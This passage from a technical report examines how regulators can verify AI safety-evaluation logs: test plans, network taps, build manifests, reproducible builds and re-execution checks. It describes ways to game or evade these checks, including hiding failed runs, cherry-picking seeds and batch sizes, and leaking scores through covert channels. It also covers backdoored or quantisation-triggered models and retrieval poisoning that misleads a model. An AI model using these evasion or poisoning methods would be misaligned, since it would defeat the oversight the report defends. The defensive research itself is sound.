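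None of this stops a developer from presenting an old run as a new one. For example, if a regulator orders a new evaluation after an incident, the developer could resubmit a favourable run from October. The regulator can prevent this by sending a fresh random value on the morning of the test and requiring the record to include it, because a record that contains the value must have been made after the regulator sent it.

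The value has to affect the run, or the developer can paste it into the record of the October run. For example, it can seed the random choices the model makes when it picks each token. The October reply would then almost certainly differ from the one the new seed produces, and rerunning the computation would expose the substitution. Haber and Stornetta similarly noted that a timestamp rules out only backdating, unless the stamping is part of creating the document. Their example was a telephone switch that can't connect a call without information from the previous call.

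### Runs that never reach the log

According to Mih's proposal, a log can't show that it is the producer's only log or that it contains every record the producer created. Even a perfect tree with 40 witnesses has this limitation, because a run that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbering.

Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by giving issuers a strong reason to log their certificates: browsers are meant to reject any that aren't in a log. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a similar approach for AI agents, which take actions such as changing a database. Only one component has the passwords needed to act, and a recorder must log each action before it takes effect. Rhodes and Kang, whose company develops the system, assume that the operator sets it up so that no action goes unrecorded, and don't claim that the cryptography proves this.

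Safety evaluations are harder to control in this way because the developer can learn the result of an unlogged run without showing it to anyone, and it benefits from keeping unfavourable runs out of the log.

The developer could also repeat the whole evaluation twenty times and log only the best attempt. If each of the 10,000 runs fails independently 5% of the time, a typical attempt has 500 failures and the best of twenty has about 460, a small gain for twenty times as many runs. Repeating only the failed runs is far more effective (see the first section). But the developer gains more from repeating a small test. In a test of 100 runs, where five failures are typical, the best of twenty attempts will have two or fewer about 92% of the time. If the test has a pass mark that the model reaches one time in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty attempts will pass. The developer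 can gain even more by changing the wording of the prompt between attempts.

There are at least four ways to make such omissions harder:

| Remedy | A run that was never logged | Best of twenty evaluations | Whom the monitor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan committed beforehand | Caught if the run was in the plan | Caught only if the monitor supplies the seeds and can check replies | The witnesses that dated the plan |
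| Run numbers from the monitor | Caught if the run had a number | Same as for a test plan | Nobody else, but its own server must stay online |
| Independent counts | Caught if the run used the counted service | Caught if every attempt used it | The company that counts |
| Network taps | Caught if the run's data crossed a tapped link | Same as for a single run | Its own devices, and the people who inspect and guard the site |

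**Test plans.** Before the evaluation, the developer commits to the prompts, weights, settings, grader and number of runs, and witnesses date the commitment. The log must then contain one record for each planned run, which exposes missing records. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. A plan alone doesn't prevent or reveal repeated runs, because the developer can carry out the same plan twenty times in private.

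The regulator can close most of that gap by supplying the random seeds after the developer has committed to the plan. If the developer's system always gives the same reply to the same input and seed, each run has only one correct reply, and repeating it twenty times gives the same result. The web search in the example is an exception, because the developer could repeat a run until the search returned a more helpful page. So the plan should fix the search results in advance, or the search company should sign them.

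The developer could also register twenty plans and report one, or claim that a fault had spoiled the evaluation and ask for new seeds. The regulator therefore has to keep a list of every plan and every request for new seeds. It should also choose at least some of the prompts itself. Otherwise the developer can try prompts in advance and commit only to those the model handles well.

**Run numbers.** A plan doesn't suit tests whose length nobody knows in advance. For these, the regulator's server could issue a signed number and a fresh seed at the start of each run, and the developer would have to return one record for each number. Missing records should count as failures, because otherwise the developer could hide runs with bad results by reporting that they had crashed.

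A tight deadline for returning the record doesn't stop the developer from starting twenty copies of the run at once, all with the same number, and returning the best. Only a seed that determines the reply prevents this. Runs that the developer starts without asking for a number remain invisible.

**Independent counts.** If the evaluation runs on another company's service, that company's bill gives a separate count of usage. In the example, 10,000 runs at 1,024 tokens each use about 10 million tokens, and running the whole evaluation twenty times would use about 205 million. Repeating only the failed runs adds about 526 requests. An exact count would reveal them, but they would be easy to miss in a monthly bill that included other work. The monitor also needs to know about every account the developer has.

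A developer that tests its own model on its own chips receives no such bill, but the search company could still report how many searches it handled. If it handled 200,000 and the log implies 10,000, that would suggest runs are missing. A matching count would be weaker evidence that the log is complete, because the developer could save the search results from the first run and reuse them in runs it doesn't log.

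A **network tap** is a device that copies the traffic on a network link. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has published a working draft by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, on using taps to check an AI treaty between rival nations. The draft proposes putting a tap on every outside link of a group of AI servers, with perhaps a few hundred chips in the group.

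The tap hashes everything that passes through it, without distinguishing evaluation data from other data. The monitor receives only the hashes. The producer keeps the data and receives a copy of the hashes, which it recomputes to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the producer must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers on the site, which can rerun the work. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the producer fails the check. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the recorded work, and that it takes 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one that affects 0.1%.

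Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each brings its own devices and these must agree before any result leaves the site. Both sides can inspect the glass splitters that copy the signal, but they have to trust the physical security, including guards, inspections and sensors for hidden radio signals. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya lists many unsolved engineering problems.

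Taps would make it much harder to hide a large AI service, but they could still miss a small evaluation. Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels, such as signals in the power lines, below kilobits per second, because eliminating them is much harder. Twenty failure counts come to about 280 bits, which would take less than a third of a second to send at one kilobit per second. Software already on the servers could therefore repeat the evaluation and leak only the scores. Cankaya suggests comparing the chips' capacity with the work they are known to have done, but that research is unfinished. The developer could also run the evaluation on untapped servers elsewhere, and a few of these could process 10 million tokens in hours.

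### What logs and witnesses cost

The example log's 10,000 digests take up only 320 kilobytes. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would have added them all in about six seconds.

Certificate Transparency shows what a much larger log costs. Valsorda reports that Geomys, Valsorda's software maintenance company, runs a public log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. Valsorda has since called the original estimates far too cautious. In April 2026 the log needed two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of storage, according to Valsorda's *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026). Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues most of the web's certificates, put all of its own certificates into three such logs and needed only one server to handle writes for each, according to its *Reflections on a Year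 of Sunlight* (2025). A producer's private log should cost less, since few people will download it.

Witnesses need even less equipment, because they store checkpoints rather than records. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a trial witness that shares a machine with the company's logs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes several free witnesses that the company runs, with both ML-DSA and Ed25519 keys. Its testing witness is limited to ten requests a second. Many of the available witnesses are still for testing, however, and Google's TrustFabric team is still preparing its production witness, according to Transparency.dev. A regulator that needs witnesses to be available for years would probably have to pay for reliable ones or run some of its own.

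Taps would cost far more. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept them only if they add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of AI hardware, even 1% is $100 million.

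## Pinned build identity: which program and weights a record names

The record of run 4,217 has the field `"model":"M-1"`. The developer signs and logs the record, but "M-1" is only a name, and the developer decides what it refers to. A build identity replaces the name with digests of the exact code, dependencies, weights and settings. Changing one byte of any of them changes the identity.

Other labels identify a build much less precisely than a digest does. A version name such as "M-1" can stay the same while the developer replaces the files behind it. An alias such as "M-1-latest" is meant to point to whichever model the provider currently recommends, so two runs a week apart can have the same label and different weights. A signature on a release shows who published the files, but the publisher has probably signed many releases. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes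 Inference Serving*, points out that someone who controls a model's storage could swap in an older release with a valid signature. A server that expected a particular digest would reject the older release.

### A manifest for the example run

The developer can list everything that determines the result in a file called a manifest. For the example evaluation, with the digests shortened, it might look like this:

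```
source commit     git:7d41…, sha256:c96e…
compiler          gcc 14.2, sha256:91bc…, flags -O2 -ffp-contract=off
dependencies      212 packages, list of digests sha256:e2f6…
container image   sha256:40ad…
weights           sha256:b8c3…
tokenizer         sha256:0f97…
chat template     sha256:6ce2…
number format     bfloat16 (16 bits per weight)
system prompt     sha256:d15a…
sampling          temperature 1, at most 300 tokens, new seed for each run
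harness           sha256:a30b…
grader            sha256:58f1…
```

The source commit is a snapshot of the code that runs the model, and the compiler turns that code into machine instructions. The container image packages the program with the operating-system files it needs. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The source has two digests because many code repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function, and researchers have found different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

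The developer puts the manifest into canonical form and hashes it, as it does with each record. The resulting 64 characters are the build identity, which can be included in all 10,000 records. A fuller manifest would also list the chip and its driver, because the same program can produce slightly different numbers on different machines.

### What happens when one item is missing

Suppose the manifest covers everything except the grader, which is another company's language model that the developer calls through an alias. The grader fails 500 of the 10,000 replies. That company then points the alias to a different model, which fails 300 of the same replies. The reported failure rate drops from 5% to 3%, although M-1 hasn't changed and every digest in the manifest still matches. The developer can't hash a model it doesn't hold, so to pin the grader it would need one with downloadable weights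 or a provider that publishes a build identity.

The chat template is also easy to overlook, because it often sits in a configuration file beside the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and configuration files. Someone could then hide in the template an instruction to refuse anything doubtful, and M-1 would pass more of the tests with the same weights and system prompt. A signature over the whole release would expose the change if the server checks the signature when it runs the model.

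Compiler settings can change a model's weights. Many people save memory by running a quantised copy of a model, which might store each weight in about four bits instead of 16. Making the copy involves a lot of rounding. Some processors can multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each step. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 comes to 0.0021 if the processor rounds once, but to zero if it first rounds the product to 1.23.

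Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantised the same weights on two kinds of machine with default compiler settings. The resulting files differed between machines in three of the four formats they tried. All four matched once they turned off the combined operation, as the flag `-ffp-contract=off` in the manifest does. The effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero, but a monitor comparing digests would find a mismatch and couldn't tell whether rounding or tampering had caused it.

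Publishers rarely record these settings. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. None recorded the build environment, and only 19 stated which release of the quantisation software the publisher used. In a trial with eight files, they could reproduce only one from its published description. They reproduced seven after adding the rounding setting and the precision the publisher chose for each part of the model.

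### Reproducible builds

A regulator can read the harness's source code, but the developer runs a program compiled from it. To check that the program came from that source, someone has to rebuild it and get the same digest. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate it bit for bit.

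Two untampered builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons. Suppose the developer builds the harness at 10:15 in a folder called `/home/ana/m1`, and the regulator builds it at 14:30 in `/srv/check`. The build tools may write the time and the folder's name into the program. The packaging tool may also store the source files in a different order because the two computers list them differently. The two programs do the same thing, but their digests look unrelated.

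The developer and the regulator can remove these differences as follows:

1. The developer records the version of the compiler and every dependency, and the regulator installs the same ones.
2. Both set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which makes build tools write an agreed date instead of the current time.
3. Both sort the files by name before packaging them.
4. Both build in a folder with the same path, or have the compiler leave the path out.
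5. Each hashes the finished program, and they compare digests.

These fixes have small drawbacks. According to a Debian wiki page, requiring one fixed path makes it harder to run several builds at once, and leaving paths out makes debugging harder.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, checks its packages this way on a large scale. When one of its machines builds a package, it saves a list of everything in the build environment. Independent rebuilders then recreate that environment, build the package again and compare the result with the file Debian distributes. Levsen reported in May that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in the next release matched (*reproduce.debian.net*, 2026). That month Debian also began to block new packages that nobody can reproduce (*bits from the release team*, 2026).

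Rebuilders have to compare their build with the distributed file, because building a package twice on a test system can't reveal whether someone has compromised the official build machines (Reproducible Builds, 2026). If several independent rebuilders get the same digest and the publisher's differs, the publisher's copy deserves scrutiny, though the cause may be innocent. Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as the usual reasons for a mismatch, but warns that a backdoor could be among the other causes.

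*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds the requirement, for what it calls verifiability, that an outsider who starts with only the published file must be able to find out what went into it. A manifest of digests doesn't meet this requirement if the monitor can't get the files the digests identify. AI developers usually keep the code that runs their models secret, so the regulator, or an evaluator bound to confidentiality, would have to do the rebuilding.

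### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Rebuilding doesn't help if everyone uses the same malicious compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described this attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler recognised the login program's source code and added a secret password to the compiled program. It also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to every new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source, because anyone who compiled the clean source with the existing compiler would still get a malicious one.

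In the example, a compiler of this kind could make the harness write "pass" whenever the grader returned "fail". The regulator would find nothing wrong in the source code of the harness or the compiler, and the digest of its rebuild would match the developer's.

David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second, independently written compiler. To check a compiler *A* that normally compiles itself, the regulator takes three steps:

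1. It compiles *A*'s source with the second compiler, which gives a program *B*.
2. It compiles *A*'s source again, this time with *B*, which gives a program *C*.
3. It compares *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

A different compiler produced *B*, so its instructions differ from *A*'s, but it should behave as *A*'s source code specifies. It should therefore turn that source into exactly the file an untampered *A* would produce. If *C* and *A* match, *A* contains nothing that isn't in its source. If they don't, *A* may contain malicious code, or the build may not be fully reproducible. The second compiler can have its own faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick aimed at *A*. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the compiler in the example manifest, and also used it to expose a deliberate backdoor in a small compiler.

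### Signed build records and signed models

Many publishers sign a statement of how they built the program instead of arranging for independent rebuilds. The in-toto format links the digests of a step's input files to the digests of its output files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and grades how well the build system resists tampering. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record covers the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the dependencies.

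Sigstore is a system for signing such records and files. The publisher logs in with an existing account and gets a short-lived key tied to that identity, so there is no long-term key to protect. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore hashes the file, signs the digest and uses a public log of identities and signatures.

All of this helps an investigator trace a problem, but the builder is still describing its own work. An attacker who controls the build machine can sign a false list of dependencies, though an independent rebuild would expose it.

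Model signing extends these methods to weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing tool hashes every file in a model's folder and lists the file paths and digests, and the publisher signs that list (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The chip company NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

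Fewer people check these signatures than create them. Kliukovkin reports that operators who want their servers to verify a downloaded model still have to set this up by hand. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models, was still under review in July 2026.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft without official standing, proposes a longer chain of records. The developer signs a Merkle root of the training documents, then a digest of the weights, a record of any quantisation, a record of the deployment and each reply. Each record includes a digest of the previous one, so a regulator could follow a reply back to a list of training documents. The developer would find it hard to later change its account of any one stage, but the chain doesn't show that training on those documents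 produced those weights.

Sharif also suggests rejecting a quantised model if any layer differs too much from the original. Liu and Tsai tested similar checks and found that a small, targeted edit could stay within the limit, so they recommend exact reproduction instead.

### Why weights are different

A regulator can rebuild the harness from its source, but it normally can't rebuild the weights from the training data. A second training run would cost about as much as the first, and it would usually end with different weights even if the code and data were the same. This is because computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Training spreads the work over many chips, and the order can vary from one run to the next. A tiny difference early on then affects every later step.

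Even much smaller computations can be hard to repeat exactly. Some quantised models depend on calibration statistics, which the publisher gets by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one set of these from the same model and text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but the differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised model.

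A manifest pins weights by their digest and treats them as a starting point, like a source file. The monitor can tell whether two records refer to the same weights, but not how the developer trained them.

If the weights are secret, the developer can publish a commitment to them. A bare digest hides them fairly well, because nobody can guess billions of unknown numbers. But anyone who has a likely file could hash it and compare the digests, for example to find out whether M-1 is a public model under another name. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number *r*, as it does when it commits to a single record. An evaluator with access can later hash the weights on the developer's premises and check the result against the commitment.

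The developer has to use the same commitment for the evaluation and for the released model. A new *r* would give identical weights a different value, so the regulator couldn't tell that the two models were the same. Sharif suggests hashing large models layer by layer and joining the digests in a Merkle tree. If each layer had its own random number, the developer could then show an evaluator one layer while keeping the others private.

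### A manifest doesn't show what ran

The developer writes the build identity into each record and can falsify it. A cheaper model could produce the reply in run 4,217 while the harness copies M-1's identity into the record. The regulator could then rebuild the harness and open the commitment to M-1's weights without finding anything wrong.

A manifest specifies which program and weights should have run. To find out whether they did, the monitor has to rerun the computation, rely on hardware that measured the program as it loaded, or ask for a cryptographic proof. All three methods need a manifest, because the monitor can't check a run against an unspecified program. With a manifest, if a rerun gives a different reply, the developer also can't claim that the record referred to some other version of M-1.

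### A pinned program with a backdoor

Even if the monitor knows that the pinned program ran, the program may be malicious. Suppose someone trained M-1 to stop refusing dangerous requests whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. None of the 10,000 test prompts contains it, so M-1 passes, and the developer releases exactly the weights it tested. Every digest matches and every record is true. Levsen makes the same point about ordinary software, saying that being reproducible doesn't make it more secure.

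Quantisation allows a subtler attack, in which weights seem harmless at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantises them. Sharif cites research in which this worked 88.7% of the time. Liu and Tsai note that exact reproduction doesn't prevent this, since honestly quantising malicious weights still produces a malicious model. The build identity would at least show that the quantised model isn't the one the developer tested. If a researcher discovers a backdoor a year later, the digest identifies every record and deployment that used the affected weights.

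### Signed text with vectors that don't match

Pinning each file separately also does little to show whether the files belong together. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied this problem in systems that look up passages in a local collection before answering a question. Such a system turns each passage and the question into embedding vectors, lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then gives the language model the passages whose vectors point in directions most similar to the question's.

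Computing vectors is slow on small devices, so publishers can send them with the text in a signed package. A dishonest publisher could send harmless text with vectors that rank the wrong passage first in a search. The signature would be valid, and a person reviewing the text would see nothing unusual.

The device could recompute each vector and accept the publisher's version if the angle between the two is small enough. Some tolerance seems necessary because different machines round differently. But if the right passage is 40° from the question and its closest rival is 45° away, an attacker can put the rival first by turning its vector more than 5° toward the question. In general, the attack works if the gap between the two angles is smaller than the tolerance.

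Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these gaps for more than 3,000 questions with each of two embedding models, BGE-M3 and MiniLM. They used only questions for which honest vectors ranked the right passage first. The table shows the share of these questions that an attacker who knew the question in advance could redirect by changing one vector.

| Tolerance | BGE-M3 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04° (rounding differences between two types of processor) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
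| 2.6° | 25% | 17% |
| 8.1° | 75% | 55% |
| 25.3° (wide enough for nearly all honest 8-bit MiniLM vectors) | 100% | 98% |

An attacker that knew only other questions about the same passage did less well. It could redirect 2–5% of the questions at a tolerance of 2.6° and 44–81% at 25.3°.

They also tested the attack on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, running a language model with three billion parameters. The attacker added a note saying that the requested information wasn't in the collection, and gave the note a vector that would get it retrieved. With the 25.3° tolerance, the model's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 75% to 39%. With the 2.6° tolerance, it was 74%, because this off-topic note needed a much larger change to its vector than that tolerance allowed.

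The simplest remedy is for the device to compute its own vectors and discard the publisher's. With MiniLM, this took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 pieces of text. Databases that store vectors in compressed form can instead compare the compressed codes and replace any that differ only through rounding. This method accepted every unaltered vector in the samples. In a test on a collection of 57,638 documents, it caught all 60 altered vectors, which a tolerance check had passed. Both authors work for a company that develops software in this area, but they have released their code and data.

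If the example evaluation used a local collection instead of a web search, its manifest would need digests of the text, the vectors, the embedding model and the settings used to turn text into vectors. The monitor would also have to recompute some vectors to check that they match the text.

### What pinning costs

Hashing large weights adds little time if the server does it while downloading them. Kliukovkin measured this with 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The download took 37 minutes, and computing the SHA-256 digest at the same time added less than 0.1%. Hashing the file afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

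Reproducible builds take far more work. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility-related bugs fixed in Debian over more than a decade. Python, the language of much AI software, is further behind. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages with two automated tools. The tools built 68% and 57% of the releases, and only 15% and 19% of those builds, respectively, matched the published files byte for byte. The experiment took about 24 days on one computer and produced 1.8 terabytes of data. Many of the mismatches were harmless. Software that ignores known harmless differences can accept a much larger share of builds, but the monitor then has to trust that software's rules.

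Builds also stop working over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible and found that only 84% still built. A developer whose log must stay checkable for ten years should therefore archive the compiler, dependencies and container image as well as their digests.

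## Re-running a logged run to check its output

A manifest tells the monitor which program and weights a record names. With those files, the monitor can run the computation again and compare the results, which is known as re-execution. For run 4,217, the monitor would take four steps:

1. Load the build in the manifest and check every file against its digest.
2. Feed in the logged prompt, search result, settings and random seed.
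3. Compare the model's reply with the logged reply.
4. Run the pinned grader on the reply and compare the scores.

If the developer changed "fail" to "pass", the last step exposes the change. If the developer wrote the reply by hand or used a cheaper model, the third step should expose that. The monitor takes the search result from the log, so a rerun can't show that the search was real. A match also doesn't show when the developer did the run or how many other runs it did.

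The third step is harder than it looks, because two honest runs of the same model on the same input can give different replies.

### Why honest runs can differ

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. As in training, the rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
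- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Near 100 million, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of eight. In the second line the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

To write each token, a language model adds up many long lists of numbers to produce a score for every token it could write next. The software then uses the scores and the random seed to pick one. Rounding usually changes the scores too little to affect the choice, but it can change which token the software picks when two are nearly tied. The rest of the reply then continues from different text.

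Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how often this happens. Its researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

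The main cause was the batch size, the number of requests the server was processing together. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, has many cores that work in parallel, and small programs called kernels divide the work among them. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and add the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The software may also use a different kernel for a different batch size, chip or software version.

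The server would give the same results for the same requests in the same batch, but a user can't control how many other people are using it.

Atomic additions do cause randomness, because several cores add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order can vary between runs. But a language model normally needs none to produce a reply, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

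### Repeating a run bit for bit

If the differences come from known causes, a monitor that knows the details of the original run should be able to reproduce it exactly. Cankaya tested this on rented NVIDIA GPUs with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, and didn't modify either. The test prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs gave identical numbers, down to the last bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

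- the type of GPU
- the versions of all the software, including the code for the model's attention layers
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that decodes it
- the number of GPUs sharing the work within each layer
- the batch size

Two GPUs of the same type gave identical results, even when they came from different cloud providers. Some closely related types also matched, such as the H100 and the newer H200, but the A100 and the H100 did not. Small software updates often made no difference, but a larger one changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

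Cankaya found true randomness only in some models with weights compressed to integers, and traced it to kernels that used atomic additions. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one kernel but identical results with another. A developer who wants a checkable log can therefore avoid the few kernels that cause the randomness.

Most of the conditions can go in the manifest, because they don't change while the model runs. The batch size can change, so the developer has to log it for each forward pass (the computation that produces one more token). A 300-token reply takes about 300 passes. At two bytes per batch size, this adds 600 bytes to each record and 6 MB to the whole log. If the server handles new prompts and half-finished replies in the same pass, the developer also has to log each request's status and length.

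The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results, so the monitor should be able to replace those requests with dummy text. The developer can then keep its other customers' prompts private.

Cankaya also suggests logging a digest of the model's internal values at the last layer and last token of a run. Those values depend on almost everything the model computed before them, so they reveal changes that don't alter the reply's text. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes per record.

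**Emulating a GPU.** A monitor may not have the right type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. To build it, Cankaya measured how the chips approximate functions such as exponentials and stored the results in tables of up to 4 GB. For one type of layer in Qwen3 4B, a small model, the emulator matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly. For the more complicated attention layer, it matched all 71 million values in a test on the A100. It also reproduced a full pass through the model's 36 blocks.

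On the H100 with a 100-token prompt, the emulator failed to match 38% of the values in one operation because NVIDIA's software used a proprietary kernel. The problem did not occur at 250 tokens. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya expects it to extend to them, since they use the same basic operations.

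A monitor that uses a different card can still detect large changes. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, changing the format of the weights caused differences 21 to 27 times as large as changing the card did. The effect of a different batch size was too small to distinguish from the effect of the card.

**Choosing a favourable batch size.** A dishonest developer could also pass bit-exact replay by choosing the batch size that gives the reply it likes best. With ordinary kernels, the correct reply to a given prompt and seed can depend on the batch size. The developer could try batch sizes from 1 to 64, keep its preferred reply and truthfully log the batch size that produced it, so the monitor's rerun would match. This would help the developer only where the model was close to giving a different answer, but those may be the cases that matter in a safety test. The test plan should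 therefore fix the batch size in advance or require kernels that give the same result for every batch size.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel always adds the numbers for a request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. For example, it might always split a sum into blocks of 256 numbers, even if this leaves some cores idle. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

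Reports differ on how much batch-invariant software slows a model down. Cankaya's paper puts the slowdown in this work at about 20%, but in the original that figure is for matrix multiplication alone. In a test of a whole server, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions, about 60% longer, though the researchers had made little effort to optimise it. Newer versions may lose much less speed. According to Cankaya, the technical report for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, claims minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels. SGLang, another popular program for running models, has also adopted the approach, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

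Even a 60% slowdown would hardly matter for the example evaluation, since 10,000 short runs take little compute. A company serving millions of customers might prefer to log batch sizes, because a slowdown that large would be a serious problem at its scale.

With batch-invariant kernels, the outputs also don't show whether a developer secretly added requests to a batch. The added requests may change the last digits of the results when the kernels are ordinary ones, and an exact rerun would then fail. An inspector looking for secret computation might therefore prefer ordinary kernels, although even these don't always reveal the batch size. In Cankaya's tests, batch size had no effect on the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

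### What to do about a mismatch

If a replay should match the log exactly and doesn't, the developer may have cheated, but it may also have logged the wrong software version or had a hardware fault. In a draft on treaty verification, Cankaya warns against excusing every mismatch as a glitch, because a covert adversary can then use glitches as cover, and against treating every glitch as cheating, because the agreement will then soon collapse. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which harmless faults occur, and agreeing in advance on the steps of an investigation.

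Accepting a re-run whose output nearly matches the log carries the same risk as accepting embedding vectors that nearly match. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, computed embedding vectors on a small AI chip that uses 8-bit integers. The chip gave identical bits for three different batch sizes, so a device could check vectors exactly against earlier ones from the same chip. But the chip's vectors differed so much from ordinary floating-point ones that a check comparing the two would have to tolerate an angle of 38°, which would leave essentially every question they evaluated open to attack. They recommend investigating any mismatch and never falling back on a tolerance. They didn't test whether two chips of the same model agree.

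### Statistical comparison

Exact replay isn't always possible. The developer may not have logged the batch sizes, or the monitor may have different hardware. The monitor can then check whether the differences between the logged and re-run outputs are about as large as rounding alone would cause.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this with the text of the reply and the random seed. Many programs pick each token by adding random noise to all the scores and taking the highest total. If the monitor has the seed, it can generate the same noise. It then feeds the prompt and the logged reply through the model and computes, for each token,

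*d* = (highest total) − (total of the logged token).

If the logged token is the one the monitor would have picked, *d* is zero. If two tokens were nearly tied and rounding changed which one was picked, *d* is small. If the developer used another model or seed, *d* is often large. The monitor caps extreme values of *d*, averages over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

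A monitor can check a logged reply faster than it could generate the reply again, because it already has all the tokens and can process them together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed-up of three to five times. Exact replay generally can't process the tokens together, because doing so changes the rounding.

In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The table shows how many tokens the method needed to reliably detect various changes in two eight-billion-parameter models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column converts this into 300-token replies.

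| Change | Tokens needed | Replies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 | 1–2 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | 1–2 |
| Model's memory of earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–17 |

The result for wrong seeds can help catch a developer that repeats failed runs. If the regulator supplied the seed and the developer secretly used another, checking one or two replies may be enough to show it.

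The method was weaker with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest runs came from several types of GPU. It couldn't reliably detect when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0, although it could when the monitor and the provider used the same hardware and software. Other ways of combining the token scores also helped.

The seed makes the check much harder to fool. A simpler test would measure only how likely the logged tokens are on average under the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average looked right. The simpler test's detection fell almost to chance, while the test with the seed still worked.

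**Fingerprints of internal values.** *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its text. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. It saves the largest values because rounding affects them less. The monitor recomputes them and rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. It also rejects the run if the remaining digits differ too much.

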